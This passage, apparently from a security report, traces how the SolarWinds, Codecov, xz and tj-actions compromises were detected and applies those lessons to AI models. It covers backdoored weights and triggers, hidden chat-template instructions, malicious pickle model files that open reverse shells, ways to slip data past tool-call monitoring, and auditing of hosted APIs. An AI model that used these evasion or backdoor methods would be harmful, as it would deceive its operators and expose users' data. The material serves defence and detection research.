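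Volexity encountered the attackers before anyone else is known to have, although it did not know at the time who they were or that SolarWinds was involved. Volexity's *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020) describes three break-ins at one US think tank in late 2019 and 2020. In the first, Volexity found and removed tools that had let the intruders stay unnoticed for several years. The intruders then returned through a flaw in the think tank's mail server.

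Near the end of the second break-in, Volexity saw the intruders open a mailbox that a second login step should have protected. The mail server's log showed a correct user name and password and no request for a second step. The log from Duo, which provided the second step, showed no login attempt. Neither log looked unusual alone, but a normal login would have appeared in both. Volexity found that the intruders had stolen a secret key from the mail server and used it to forge proof that the second step had already taken place.

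The third break-in, in June and July 2020, came through Orion. Volexity first noticed strange administrative commands on the mail server and irregularities in how phones synchronised with it. The intruders were exporting selected people's mail and had added their own devices to the list of those allowed to fetch it. Volexity then found in the network traffic that the Orion server had been making the unusual DNS queries. Most had failed, but between 30 June and 16 July the replies referred the server to another of the attackers' domains. The attackers began moving through the network later in July.

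By the summer of 2020 Volexity suspected the right machine and had seen the backdoor's traffic, but it could not tell whether the attackers had used an unknown flaw in Orion or got in some other way. The machines had restarted several times before Volexity arrived, which wiped their memory, and the attackers had deleted logs. Volexity therefore thought it was in no position to report the matter to SolarWinds. Volexity's earlier experience at the think tank probably made the cause harder to guess, because the intruders had already returned by another route after one eviction. Volexity's Steven Adair told Wired, as Longreads' *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever* (2023) quotes him, "We shut down one door, and they quickly went to the other." An investigator with that experience would expect yet another way in, and would have little reason to think of an update that thousands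 of other organisations had also installed.

Some weeks earlier, in late May 2020, the US Justice Department had noticed unusual traffic between a server running a trial version of Orion and an unfamiliar system on the internet, according to a Wired report quoted in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023). Wired relied on unnamed people familiar with the incident. The department appears to be the government agency in the SEC's allegation about May 2020. It had previously said it learned of the hack on 24 December 2020, according to Techzine's *‘Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020’*.

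The department asked Mandiant, which belonged to FireEye, to help find out whether someone had hacked the server, and it also brought in Microsoft. The investigators suspected that the hackers had broken into the server directly, perhaps through a flaw in Orion, and they contacted SolarWinds. beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*, quoting Wired, reports that the investigators named a file they thought might be involved. SolarWinds' engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code. The exchange stopped in July without an answer, and the department bought Orion a month later.

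The investigators were looking for a programming mistake, which probably shaped their search. If the SolarWinds engineers opened the file's source code, they would have found it clean, because the attackers' tool replaced the code only during a build. Comparing the file on the department's server with one built from the clean source would have been more useful, but someone would have had to suspect the build process to ask for that comparison.

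Palo Alto Networks came closest of all, on its own network. Its Orion server sent a DNS query for the attackers' domain on 29 September 2020. The connection was brief and brought in nothing harmful, and it is unclear whether anyone noticed it at the time. On 5 October the server connected again and downloaded another malicious program, which the company's security product recognised by its behaviour and blocked. The security team isolated the server, established that no data had been lost and notified SolarWinds. Unit 42 later wrote, "We thought this was an isolated incident."

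That account comes from a company describing the success of a product it sells, but the company also admits a failure, which makes the account more credible. The team had seen the server make a connection it shouldn't have made, and they had the downloaded program. Because the defence had worked, there was no damage to explain, so the matter no longer seemed urgent. FireEye called SolarWinds sixty-eight days after the program was blocked.

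| 2020 | Who noticed | What the records showed | How they explained it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | US Justice Department | an Orion trial server contacting an unfamiliar system | a break-in, possibly through a flaw in Orion |
| July | Volexity, at a think tank | odd commands on the mail server, then odd DNS queries from Orion | a break-in through the Orion server, by unknown means |
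| 29 September and 5 October | Palo Alto Networks | a DNS query, then an attempt to run a malicious program | an isolated attack |
| Late November | FireEye | a second phone registered to an employee's account | an intruder with stolen access |

Only SolarWinds could have compared several of these reports. It later thought two old support cases might be related. One involved two outside security companies, which fits the Justice Department's report with Mandiant and Microsoft. Palo Alto Networks' notice of 5 October fits neither case, unless SolarWinds recorded it as the other one, which is dated November.

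The SEC's complaint suggests that some employees did see a connection. According to CRN's *SEC*, it quotes a July 2020 email in which an engineer said he was "spooked" by activity at a customer. Alston & Bird (2023), a law firm, summarises an October 2020 message in which a security employee wrote that he had "lied" when he told a customer that the company had seen no similar activity elsewhere. If that is true, at least one person at SolarWinds knew in October that two customers had reported the same kind of trouble. These remain allegations, and *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024) reports that in July 2024 a court threw out most of the SEC's case, keeping only the claims about a security statement on the company's website.

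Organisations outside SolarWinds also shared little information. Volexity had told SolarWinds nothing, and the Justice Department's inquiry was not public. Pixel Envy's *Inside the SolarWinds Breach* quotes Wired on the autumn of 2020, when suspicion was growing in government and the security industry, but officials who normally talked freely with outside experts had gone quiet. Each investigator was therefore trying to explain one odd server, which a stolen password could explain at least as well as a tampered update. A tampered update becomes a much better explanation when four unconnected organisations each have an odd server.

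### The second phone at FireEye

The alert that led FireEye to recognize the compromise concerned an employee's account, not Orion's traffic. FireEye's chief executive described it to Congress in Mandia (2021), *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*. FireEye's staff logged in with a password and a code sent to their phone. In late November 2020, an alert showed that one employee's account had registered a second phone to receive codes. People often do this when a popular new phone comes out, and a busy team could have closed the alert on that assumption. FireEye's team followed up and established that the employee had no new phone, which meant somebody else was using the account.

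By then the attackers had been in FireEye's network for several months. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* reports that Mandia told a Senate committee they kept their visits short, with a few hours of activity on one day and then nothing for a week. FireEye had not found the backdoor through its queries or disguised connections, although the company's business is detecting such activity.

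More than 100 employees worked on the case over the following weeks. FireEye had installed recording tools on its machines in advance, so it had the kind of evidence that restarts had destroyed at the think tank. On 8 December it announced publicly that a state-sponsored group had probably attacked it and had taken tools that FireEye used to test its customers' security. It still did not know how the attackers had got in. According to Mandia, the team followed up almost every lead, and these led it to examine one of its SolarWinds servers. It then decompiled the whole Orion platform, turning the finished program back into code people can read, and found the backdoor there.

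Mandia dates this work to after the 8 December announcement, and FireEye told SolarWinds on the 12th. Recognition therefore came within those four days, so the dwell time of 296 days is too long by at most four days.

Telemetry showed FireEye that it had an intruder, but people had to read Orion's code to learn that the intruder had got in through a tampered update. Volexity and the Justice Department had found intrusions and suspected an Orion server months earlier, but nobody went on to do the laborious work of reading the code. FireEye had specialists who could read compiled code and a strong motive, since a foreign intelligence service had its tools, but few other victims would have had either.

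After the discovery, FireEye listed records that other victims could check for signs of the same attackers. One account might log in from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them, or one machine might log in to many others under many different accounts. These checks can reveal the attackers' later activity, but only to an organisation that knows what its normal logins look like. The attackers had prepared for some of them by connecting mostly through addresses in the victim's own country and giving their machines names copied from the victim's network.

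### A build machine with an unexpected destination

The product's own traffic led to a much quicker discovery in 2025. The component tj-actions/changed-files lists the files a programmer has changed, and it runs on the machines that build and test software for projects on GitHub. More than 23,000 projects used it. On 14 March 2025 an attacker moved its existing version labels to malicious code, so projects that had used the same version for months received the malicious code. It searched the build machine's memory for passwords and access keys and printed them into the build log, which anyone could read if the project was public.

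StepSecurity, a company that monitors build machines, noticed that builds using the component were connecting to an address they had not contacted in earlier runs. It published a warning the same day, and GitHub removed the component on 15 March. The dwell time was less than a day. Codecov's was 60 days, although its altered script also ran on build machines and made them connect to an unfamiliar address.

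Whether anyone noticed the unusual connections depended mainly on whether someone was comparing them with a list of expected addresses. A build machine repeats the same job and contacts the same few addresses each time, so a new one stands out. An Orion server is much harder to monitor this way because it communicates with every device on the network. Even so, an operator could have allowed it to contact only SolarWinds on the internet, which would have blocked connections to the attackers' command servers and left a record of each attempt.

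The attacker who compromised tj-actions also made a mistake that others could avoid. The secrets leaked through the ordinary build log, so the theft itself needed no new connection. The altered component made a suspicious connection only because it fetched a second script from elsewhere. If the attacker had put the whole script in the component, a list of network destinations would probably have shown nothing unusual.

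### What a tampered model would leave in the records

An attacker who tampers only with a model's weights needs no servers, domains or disguised traffic, because the trigger arrives in the text the model receives, perhaps from an ordinary user. A model with a planted behaviour could run for years on a machine without internet access, with the same network log as a clean model. Everything the Justice Department and Palo Alto Networks noticed depended on a connection that a backdoored model would not make.

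Code that runs when a model is loaded can open connections, which would look much like those of the altered tj-actions component, so the same remedy applies. A server that runs a model downloads the files once and then has little reason to initiate connections to the internet. An operator who records every outgoing connection and every process that the model's program starts should see any connections the loading code makes. The recording has to continue for as long as the program runs, because a backdoor that waits two weeks before acting, as the one in Orion did, would be missed by watching only the first start. On a server that restarts often, malicious code could keep track of its waiting period in a file, so the record should also include the files that the program writes.

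The attacker's later use of the access is harder to trace back to a model. Suppose a backdoored model writes code for a company's website and leaves out a check on who may read customer accounts, and the attacker uses the gap months later. The website's logs might show someone reading other people's accounts, and an investigator would soon find the missing check, but it would look like a common programming mistake. To trace it to the model, the investigator would need to know that a model wrote that line, which version of the model it was, and what request it was answering, and then find the same mistake in code written for similar requests elsewhere. FireEye could decompile Orion and read the backdoor, but nobody can do that with a model's weights.

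### Logs of tool calls

Many operators now connect models to tools, which are programs that search the web, read files, send email or run commands. The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request, known as a tool call, that gives the tool's name and the details in an agreed format. A separate program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input.

Every action a model takes through its tools passes through a program that the operator controls and that can log it, which makes detection easier. The Orion backdoor could switch off security services on the server where it ran, but a model can do this only if one of its tools allows it. A tool that runs commands does, since a single command can start a program that keeps acting without further calls. The call log would then show the command but miss most of its effects. An operator can detect these effects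 by comparing the model's calls with the connections and processes recorded on the machine, much as Volexity compared the mail server's log with Duo's.

| Part of the model artifact | Can it communicate? | What an operator would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | no, only through the model's text and tool calls | the complete input and output of each request, and the version of the model |
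| Chat template | no, but it can add text that the user doesn't see | the text as the model receives it, after the template has processed it |
| Loading code | yes, with the permissions of whoever started it | connections, processes and file changes for as long as the program runs |
| Model connected to tools | through the program that carries out the calls | each call with its details and result, and what the tool then did on the machine |

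Someone still has to review the record of tool calls, and that can take hours a day. Suppose a company's assistant sends 10,000 emails a day, and 2 percent of them go to addresses it has never written to before. An alert for new addresses would fire 200 times a day. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them would take six hours and forty minutes. A planted behaviour that forwards one confidential file a month would trigger one alert in 6,000, and that alert might look like all the others, just as the second phone at FireEye looked like any other second phone. The company would do better to let the assistant write only to approved addresses, so that the attempt to forward the file is blocked and stands out in the record.

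An attacker who expects such a rule can plan around it. A model allowed to search the web could include a few words of a confidential document in a search query, and the connection would go to the approved search service. The Orion backdoor similarly hid by imitating the product's normal traffic. An operator could find the words only by reading the queries.

Even a plainly harmful tool call doesn't prove tampering. The model may have made a mistake or followed an instruction hidden in a web page or document it was reading. Such attacks need no access to the weights, so an investigator would be right to consider them first. The Justice Department's investigators reasoned similarly when they looked for a flaw in Orion.

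An investigator of a model has one advantage over Volexity, which lost much of the evidence when restarts wiped the memory of the think tank's machines. A language model usually keeps nothing between requests except the text that the operator's program feeds back to it. If the operator has stored all of that text and the version of the model, the investigator can run the same model on the same input again. The investigator might need several runs, because operators normally let models choose partly at random among likely words. If the harmful call keeps recurring and the input contains no instruction to make it, compromised weights become a serious possibility. If the model has a backdoor, the trigger is somewhere in the stored text, and the investigator can look for it by removing one passage after another until the behaviour stops.

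This depends on operators keeping complete inputs, which is expensive and often unwelcome. The inputs contain whatever users typed, including things that privacy rules or contracts may require the operator to delete after some weeks. A log with only the tool's name and the time of the call would show that something odd happened without explaining it, leaving the investigator in a position much like Volexity's in July 2020.

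### An intruder at a model hub

An intrusion at a model hub can affect everyone who downloads from it, because an intruder who can write to the hub's storage can replace a model's files. Connection and login records can show which accounts and storage the intruder reached, unless the intruder deleted the records, as the attackers at the think tank did. Checking whether a particular model is still the one its maker uploaded requires comparing its files with the originals.

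## Comparing a file with a reference copy

A Codecov customer found the altered script by checking whether it was the right file. This kind of check can be done without knowing what the attacker's code does, and it works even if the code never runs. But someone has to compare the file with a reference copy, meaning an independent copy or record of the file that the attacker hasn't also altered.

### How a customer found the added line

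Codecov served the script from Google Cloud Storage and published its hashes on GitHub. The attacker's key gave access to the storage but not the GitHub account, so the attacker changed the script without changing the published hashes. On the morning of 1 April 2021, a customer computed the SHA-256 hash of a downloaded copy, saw that it differed from the one on GitHub, and wrote to Codecov's security address.

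SHA-256 is a standard procedure that turns a file of any length into 64 characters. It reads the file in blocks of 64 bytes and mixes each block into a running value, which becomes the hash after the last block. Changing a single letter gives a completely different result:

| Text | First 16 characters of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

The attacker's addition was on line 525 of the script. The running value is the same for both versions until the first changed block, and the mixing then carries the difference through to the final hash, however long the script is and even though every other line is genuine. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the attacker could not have adjusted the rest of the script to compensate. The hash doesn't show where the change is, so someone has to compare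 the two versions side by side to find it.

The attacker had written the line to cause as little trouble as possible. Codecov and the security company Rapid7 (2021) both published the line, which runs curl, a program that sends data over the internet. It sets curl to print nothing and give up after half a second, and it lets the script continue if the sending fails. A build machine that couldn't reach the attacker's address would have shown no error and lost at most half a second.

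Codecov later admitted that customers could always have checked the hash, but that it had not fully or properly documented how. The usual command for running the script also made checking harder, because it passed the download straight to the program that executed it without saving a file to hash. Five weeks after the discovery, *Validating the Bash Script on CI* (Hu, 2021) gave new instructions for saving the script, reading its version number, fetching the hashes for that version from GitHub, and comparing them with the script's hash before running it.

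According to SecurityWeek, Codecov claimed more than 29,000 enterprise users, and only one is known to have reported a mismatch. It is unclear whether that customer had been checking since January. If so, its earlier downloads must have fallen in periods when the attacker had restored the original script.

### The same check in the other cases

The line that activated the xz backdoor was only in the release archives, in a file called build-to-host.m4. According to the message that Patrakov reposted, the xz repository didn't use that file, and the file's original source didn't contain the line. Comparing the archives with either the repository or the original source would therefore have exposed it.

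Nobody is known to have made that comparison before Freund. Release archives normally contain files that the maker's tools generate, so they differ from the repository even without tampering. The line would have appeared among many harmless differences. A hash published with the archive would not have helped, because the attacker's account made the archive.

By 30 March 2024, Arch Linux was building xz from the repository instead and checking the code against a stored hash. Patrakov repeated the build from a mirror, and the hash matched. But the attacker had openly put the disguised test files in the repository, so the match showed only that Arch had an unchanged copy of the attacker's version 5.6.1. The build did, however, lack the line that activated the backdoor.

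LiteLLM version 1.82.8 had no reference copy to compare with, which was itself a warning. Maintainers normally mark the code behind each release with a tag on GitHub. FutureSearch found no tag or release there for this version, and concluded that someone had uploaded it directly to PyPI. An installer could refuse any version without a tag, but this would cause some delay, since maintainers sometimes tag late or forget. FutureSearch also thought the maintainer's accounts were very likely fully compromised. If so, the attackers could have got around such a rule by adding a tag, but they would have had to either show the malicious code on GitHub or leave a mismatch between the tagged code and the PyPI package.

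SolarWinds' customers had what looked like a stronger guarantee, a digital signature. To sign a file, the maker computes its hash and processes the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes the altered component as a modified version of a signed plugin. It had a valid signature because SolarWinds signed it after the tampering. Two customers who compared their copies of it would have found them identical.

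| | Possible reference copy | What a comparison would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Codecov | hashes on GitHub | a mismatch, whenever the altered version was up |
| xz utils | the repository, or the original build-to-host file | the activating line, among ordinary differences |
| event-stream | flatmap-stream's public code | malicious code that was only in the npm package |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | a tagged release on GitHub | no such release |
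| SolarWinds | a separate build from the clean source | a different component |

SolarWinds could have made the reference copy in the last row by building Orion again on another machine. That works only if two builds of the same source give the same bytes, and ordinary builds often differ because they include details such as the build time. Debian, the distribution Freund was using, has spent years removing these differences, and Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that over 96 percent of its packages are now identical in repeated test builds. An independent rebuild would have exposed the SolarWinds compromise but not the one in xz, because rebuilding from the same compromised archive reproduces the backdoor.

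### Hashes and signatures for models

Hugging Face shows a SHA-256 hash for each large file, and a user can compare it with the hash of the downloaded weights, just as Codecov's customer did. This exposes a damaged download or a tampered copy from another site. It doesn't expose altered weights uploaded by an attacker who has taken over the maker's account, because Hugging Face then shows the hash of the altered file. A user who keeps the hash from an earlier download can notice when a file changes but its name stays the same. A record like this would also have exposed the tj-actions compromise, in which the attacker moved old version labels to new code.

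A signature can connect the files to their maker rather than to the hub. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a common way of signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the signing tool in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced the format two months later. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tool writes the path and hash of every file in the model to a manifest, which the maker then signs.

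The manifest covers the whole model artifact, so it can reveal changes to files other than the weights. If an attacker adds a sentence to the chat template, the hashes of the weights, tokenizer and configuration still match but the template's hash does not, so the user also learns which file to inspect.

The user still has to know who should have signed the model, because an attacker can sign an altered model with their own key and produce a valid signature. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the signer's expected identity as well as the signature. This check gives no protection if the user copies that identity from the page where the attacker put the altered model, since the attacker could have listed their own identity there.

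It is unclear how many makers sign their models. NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. Google (2025) planned to build the signing tool into the upload process of model hubs, where it would probably reach far more people than a separate command does.

The counts for Hugging Face are old and concern signed commits, in which a user signs a change to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found them in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 percent. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) notes that Hugging Face did not make its users' public keys available, so the researchers could not check signatures independently and had to rely on the site's own display of whether a signature was valid. An intruder at Hugging Face could presumably have changed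 that display too.

Even if every maker signed its models, a signature would reveal only tampering that happens after signing. An attacker who poisons the training data, or replaces the weights on the maker's server before they are signed, gets the maker's signature on the compromised model, as the SolarWinds attackers got the company's signature on a compromised software update.

### Why outsiders cannot rebuild the weights

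The remedy for SolarWinds was to build the software a second time and compare the results. Doing the same for a model would mean training it again, which takes thousands of processors and weeks or months if the model is large. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually couldn't attempt this.

Even the maker would probably get different weights by repeating the training. Computers round arithmetic results, so the order of operations can change the answer. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 in the usual 64-bit format, whereas adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Processors working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each building on the last, so a tiny difference early on can spread to nearly every weight. Two training runs without tampering would then produce files that differ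 almost everywhere, and someone comparing them could not tell an attacker's change from the rest.

A maker can force training operations to run in a fixed order, though this is slower. For a small model with public data, an outsider might then repeat the whole training. This would expose a swap of the finished weights but not poisoned data, because the second run would learn the same planted behaviour.

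### Converted and fine-tuned copies

Many people run a compressed copy of a model, often made by someone other than the model's maker, because the original is too big for their computer. This compression, called quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. For example, three weights of 0.31, −0.12 and 0.07 might share a scale of 0.05. The file then holds the scale and the whole numbers 6, −2 and 1, and the program that runs the model reads them as 0.30, −0.10 and 0.05. Because the stored weights are different, the maker's hashes and signature can't be used to check the copy.

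A signature on the compressed copy only shows who made it. To show that the copy is a faithful conversion, someone has to repeat the conversion from the original and get the same file. This looks much more promising than retraining the model, because it takes minutes or hours rather than months.

Liu and Tsai examined how often this is possible for GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. They took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which contained model weights. For each, they looked for the source weights, the version of the conversion software, the data used to guide the compression, and a record of the compiler and processor type used to build the software. None of the 198 had all four, partly because GGUF has no field for that last record. The source weights and guiding data were available for up to 148.

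They then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories of one publisher. Using only what the publisher had stated, they got one identical file. To reproduce more, they needed to know the exact compression level for each part of the model, and whether the software rounds a × b + c only once, at the end, or also after the multiplication. The rounding can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and so change the stored numbers. With both details, they reproduced seven of the eight files on an ordinary PC processor. The eighth came from an older version of the software, and none of the six setups they tried matched it.

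The guiding data were another obstacle. Liu and Tsai recomputed them for one model from the same source text. All 186 sets of values came out slightly different, typically by about 0.005 percent, which changed 141 of the 335 tables of weights in the compressed file. A checker therefore needs the publisher's own guiding data and has to trust that nobody chose them to do harm.

An attacker's changes could pass for these legitimate differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that if a checker must accept any copy that differs only as much as an honest conversion might, an attacker could make about two million small, randomly placed changes among 1.1 billion weights without being noticed. Targeted changes are a greater worry. Liu and Tsai altered the numbers for a single word in small steps, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical measures flagged the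 file. The method worked on two of the three sentences they tried, and a real attacker would have much more time to refine it.

An exact match leaves no such room, and it is achievable. With one compiler setting, each of the four types of compressed file tested came out identical on two kinds of processor. The model's error measure rose by 0.06 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, the software's developers had not made this setting the default. An exact match would still miss an attack on the original model. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and badly once compressed, and an untampered conversion of such a model produces the bad behaviour every time.

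Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, also prevents users from matching the new model to an earlier hash, because it usually changes nearly every weight. Some developers keep their additions in a separate small file, so users can still check the original weights. Otherwise, users can only compare the insides of the two models, which is a way to search for a planted behaviour but doesn't verify that the files are the same.

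### Testing a model that has no file

Many users never receive a model file. They send text to a provider's interface and get text back, and the provider could change the model behind it at any time. These users can compare answers, but the comparison has to be statistical, because words are chosen at random and even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from the interface with answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model. It counts the positions where two answers have the same word, and tests whether answers from different sources match less than answers from the same source.

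For example, if the trusted copy gives "the cat sat down" and "the cat lay down", its two outputs agree in three word positions. If the interface gives "the dog sat down" and "the dog ran off", its outputs agree in two. Comparing each trusted output with each interface output gives 3, 1, 2 and 1 matching positions, an average of 1.75. The distance is 3 + 2 − 2 × 1.75 = 1.5. For two identical models, it would average about zero.

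To see whether a distance of 1.5 is large, the tester can shuffle the four answers into new groups and recalculate the distance. The two other ways of splitting them into pairs give 0 and −1.5. The real grouping has the largest distance, but with three possible groupings that would happen by chance one time in three, so four answers are too few to show a difference.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, with up to 50 tokens per answer. They set the test's false alarm rate at 5 percent. Its median power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 percent against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It was weak at detecting weights stored with 16 bits instead of 32. In 2024 they tested 31 interfaces to Meta's Llama models at nine providers, for less than a dollar per audit, and 11 failed. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine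 providers, and all of its interfaces passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that Together AI did not see the work before publication.

A failure is much more likely to mean that the provider compressed the model to save money than that an attacker tampered with it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to three unofficial resellers of well-known models, notes that a pass does not certify the provider, since the test covers only the questions in the sample. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider might also recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

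Honest providers cause more trouble than I'd expect from the early results from 2024 alone. They add standing instructions, discourage repetition or change how randomly the model picks words, usually without documenting it.

 

*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with this by calibrating its test on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of each model. The auditor, who needs the model's weights, uses their own copy to calculate how surprising the wording of each answer from the interface is. The test then adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch and counts the answers that remain very surprising.

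The company looked for providers that answer a tenth of requests with a cheaper model, or 20 answers in an audit of 200. False alarms stayed at or below 6.9 percent on 26 apparently honest interfaces. The chance of detection was at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 settings, but it was zero in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. The company also adapted its competitors' methods, the tests by Gao and colleagues and the rank-based test, and they detected nothing under the same calibration. Because the company made these adaptations itself, independent researchers should repeat the comparison. Detecting a complete swap is easier, and Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, reports high detection rates across 240 such swaps with 250 requests each.

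### Watching a hosted model for changes

A user without a trusted copy can compare the model's current answers with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) does this with the probabilities that some providers return along with each word. One word of output per request was enough to detect a single step of further training.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that doesn't need word probabilities, which many providers don't return. The researchers search for prompts on which two words are almost exactly tied to come first in the answer. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one. The check sends five such prompts three times each.

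The method's score is how often it ranks a changed model above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, while the test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.88 for $67. When the change was a single step of further training, the method still scored 0.87.

This sensitivity is promising for detecting a planted behaviour because the user doesn't need to know the trigger. Training a model to respond to a trigger normally shifts its other answers a little too. Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a model further on computer code and detected the change from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. But both groups tested ordinary training, and an attacker could train the model to keep its other answers as close to the original as possible.

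Deciding what to do about an alarm is harder. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 interfaces for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. At that rate, a company using ten hosted models would see about 24 changes a year, nearly all of them presumably routine. One of the eight occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another, according to its public changelog. Two others may have had a similar cause. The paper doesn't explain the remaining five, and a customer would have to ask the provider, which may not know of any tampering. If the model already had a backdoor when the customer collected the first answers, there would be no change to detect.

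## Scanning model files for harmful code

Comparing files requires a reference copy, which a newly uploaded model usually lacks. A scanner can still check the model by searching its files for program code that a model has no good reason to contain. It reads the files without loading the model, so any harmful code doesn't run. Hugging Face scans the files its users upload, and security companies and independent researchers also scan models on the site.

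### Which files can run code

Many developers save their models with pickle, a Python tool that writes objects from a running program to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects. One instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls it. In an ordinary model file, these instructions fetch a function that assembles a table of weights and call it with the table's size and its position in the file.

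Pickle does not restrict which functions a file may fetch, though. The same two instructions can fetch os.system, which passes a command to the operating system. The security company JFrog's survey, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, reproduces a harmless example that opens the calculator on a Mac. An attacker could use any other command, and it would run as soon as someone opened the file.

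Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, sorted 15 common formats by whether a file can run code:

| Format | What a file can run |
|---|---|
| pickle, marshal, joblib, dill, cloudpickle | any Python code, on opening |
| HDF5, used by the Keras toolkit | Python code in a Lambda layer, a layer whose calculation the maker writes |
| SavedModel, Checkpoint, TFLite, used by TensorFlow | operations that the maker adds, with more obstacles than in pickle |
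| GGUF, ONNX | nothing known in 2024 |
| Safetensors, JSON, MsgPack, NPY/NPZ | nothing; they store numbers and simple data |

PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, usually saves them as compressed pickle files, which is why more than 55 percent of the models that Zhao and colleagues examined in mid-2024 used a pickle-based format. Hugging Face developed Safetensors as a safer replacement. A Safetensors file contains numbers and a short description of how to arrange them, so opening it does not run code from the file.

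The weights file is only one part of the model artifact. Some models come with their own loading code because standard software doesn't support their layout. This code is ordinary Python and can open network connections.

The chat template is also a small program, which the software runs on every message. It normally only assembles text. Software can confine it to that job so that it can't start other programs, but without such limits a template could run harmful code. Even a confined template can add hidden instructions. This risk applies to GGUF, a format Zhao and colleagues rated as safe. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that a GGUF file can contain a chat template and standing instructions as well as weights.

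### How a scanner examines a model

Zhao and colleagues built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. For a PyTorch model it works as follows:

1. It unpacks the compressed file and takes out the pickle file inside.
2. It translates the pickle file into a readable list of instructions, without carrying them out.
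3. It picks out the instructions that fetch or call functions and compares the functions with a list of dangerous ones, such as those that run commands.
4. Where it finds one, it reconstructs the Python code and extracts any script hidden in the function's arguments.
5. It traces where the script's data goes. Many honest programs read the name of the user's account, and many contact a website, but a model file that sends the account name to a website is suspicious.
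6. It searches the script for patterns typical of malware, such as known commands for taking control of a machine.

Researchers then read what the scanner found. For Keras models, MalHug searches the layer descriptions for Lambda layers and converts their code back into readable Python.

Simpler scanners stop at the third step. In 2024 Hugging Face combined an antivirus program with a check of the functions that each pickle file imports. This is fast enough for a huge site, but a function's name is weak evidence of its purpose, so these scanners can flag harmless code.

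### Which malicious models people found

JFrog scans every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (28 February 2024) reports that JFrog's survey counted about 100 malicious models. One was goober2, which a new user called baller423 had uploaded. Loading it opened a reverse shell, meaning that the user's machine connected to a server on a South Korean research network and waited for commands, so whoever controlled the server could control the machine.

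Someone deleted goober2, but JFrog soon found the same code, with other server addresses, in models by a user called star23. The page for one of these models warned people not to download it. Hugging Face blocked another after several users reported it, apparently because it had attacked their machines. JFrog also connected a decoy computer containing fake secrets to the attacker's server. The attacker sent no commands, and the connection ended after a day.

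JFrog suspected from the warning and the research network's address that researchers had uploaded these models, which makes its count harder to interpret. The survey says that the roughly 100 models had real, harmful payloads, but also that most "malicious" payloads on the site were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to get code to run for seemingly legitimate purposes. Perhaps the second statement covers everything the scanner flagged and the first only what remained after sorting, but the survey doesn't make this clear.

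Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models, of which 76 used pickle formats and 15 used Lambda layers. Ten came from star23, with reverse shells to servers in places including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. They also found nine malicious scripts attached to datasets, one of which stole passwords saved in the Chrome browser. They counted proofs of concept as malicious, so probably fewer than 91 of the models were meant to do harm.

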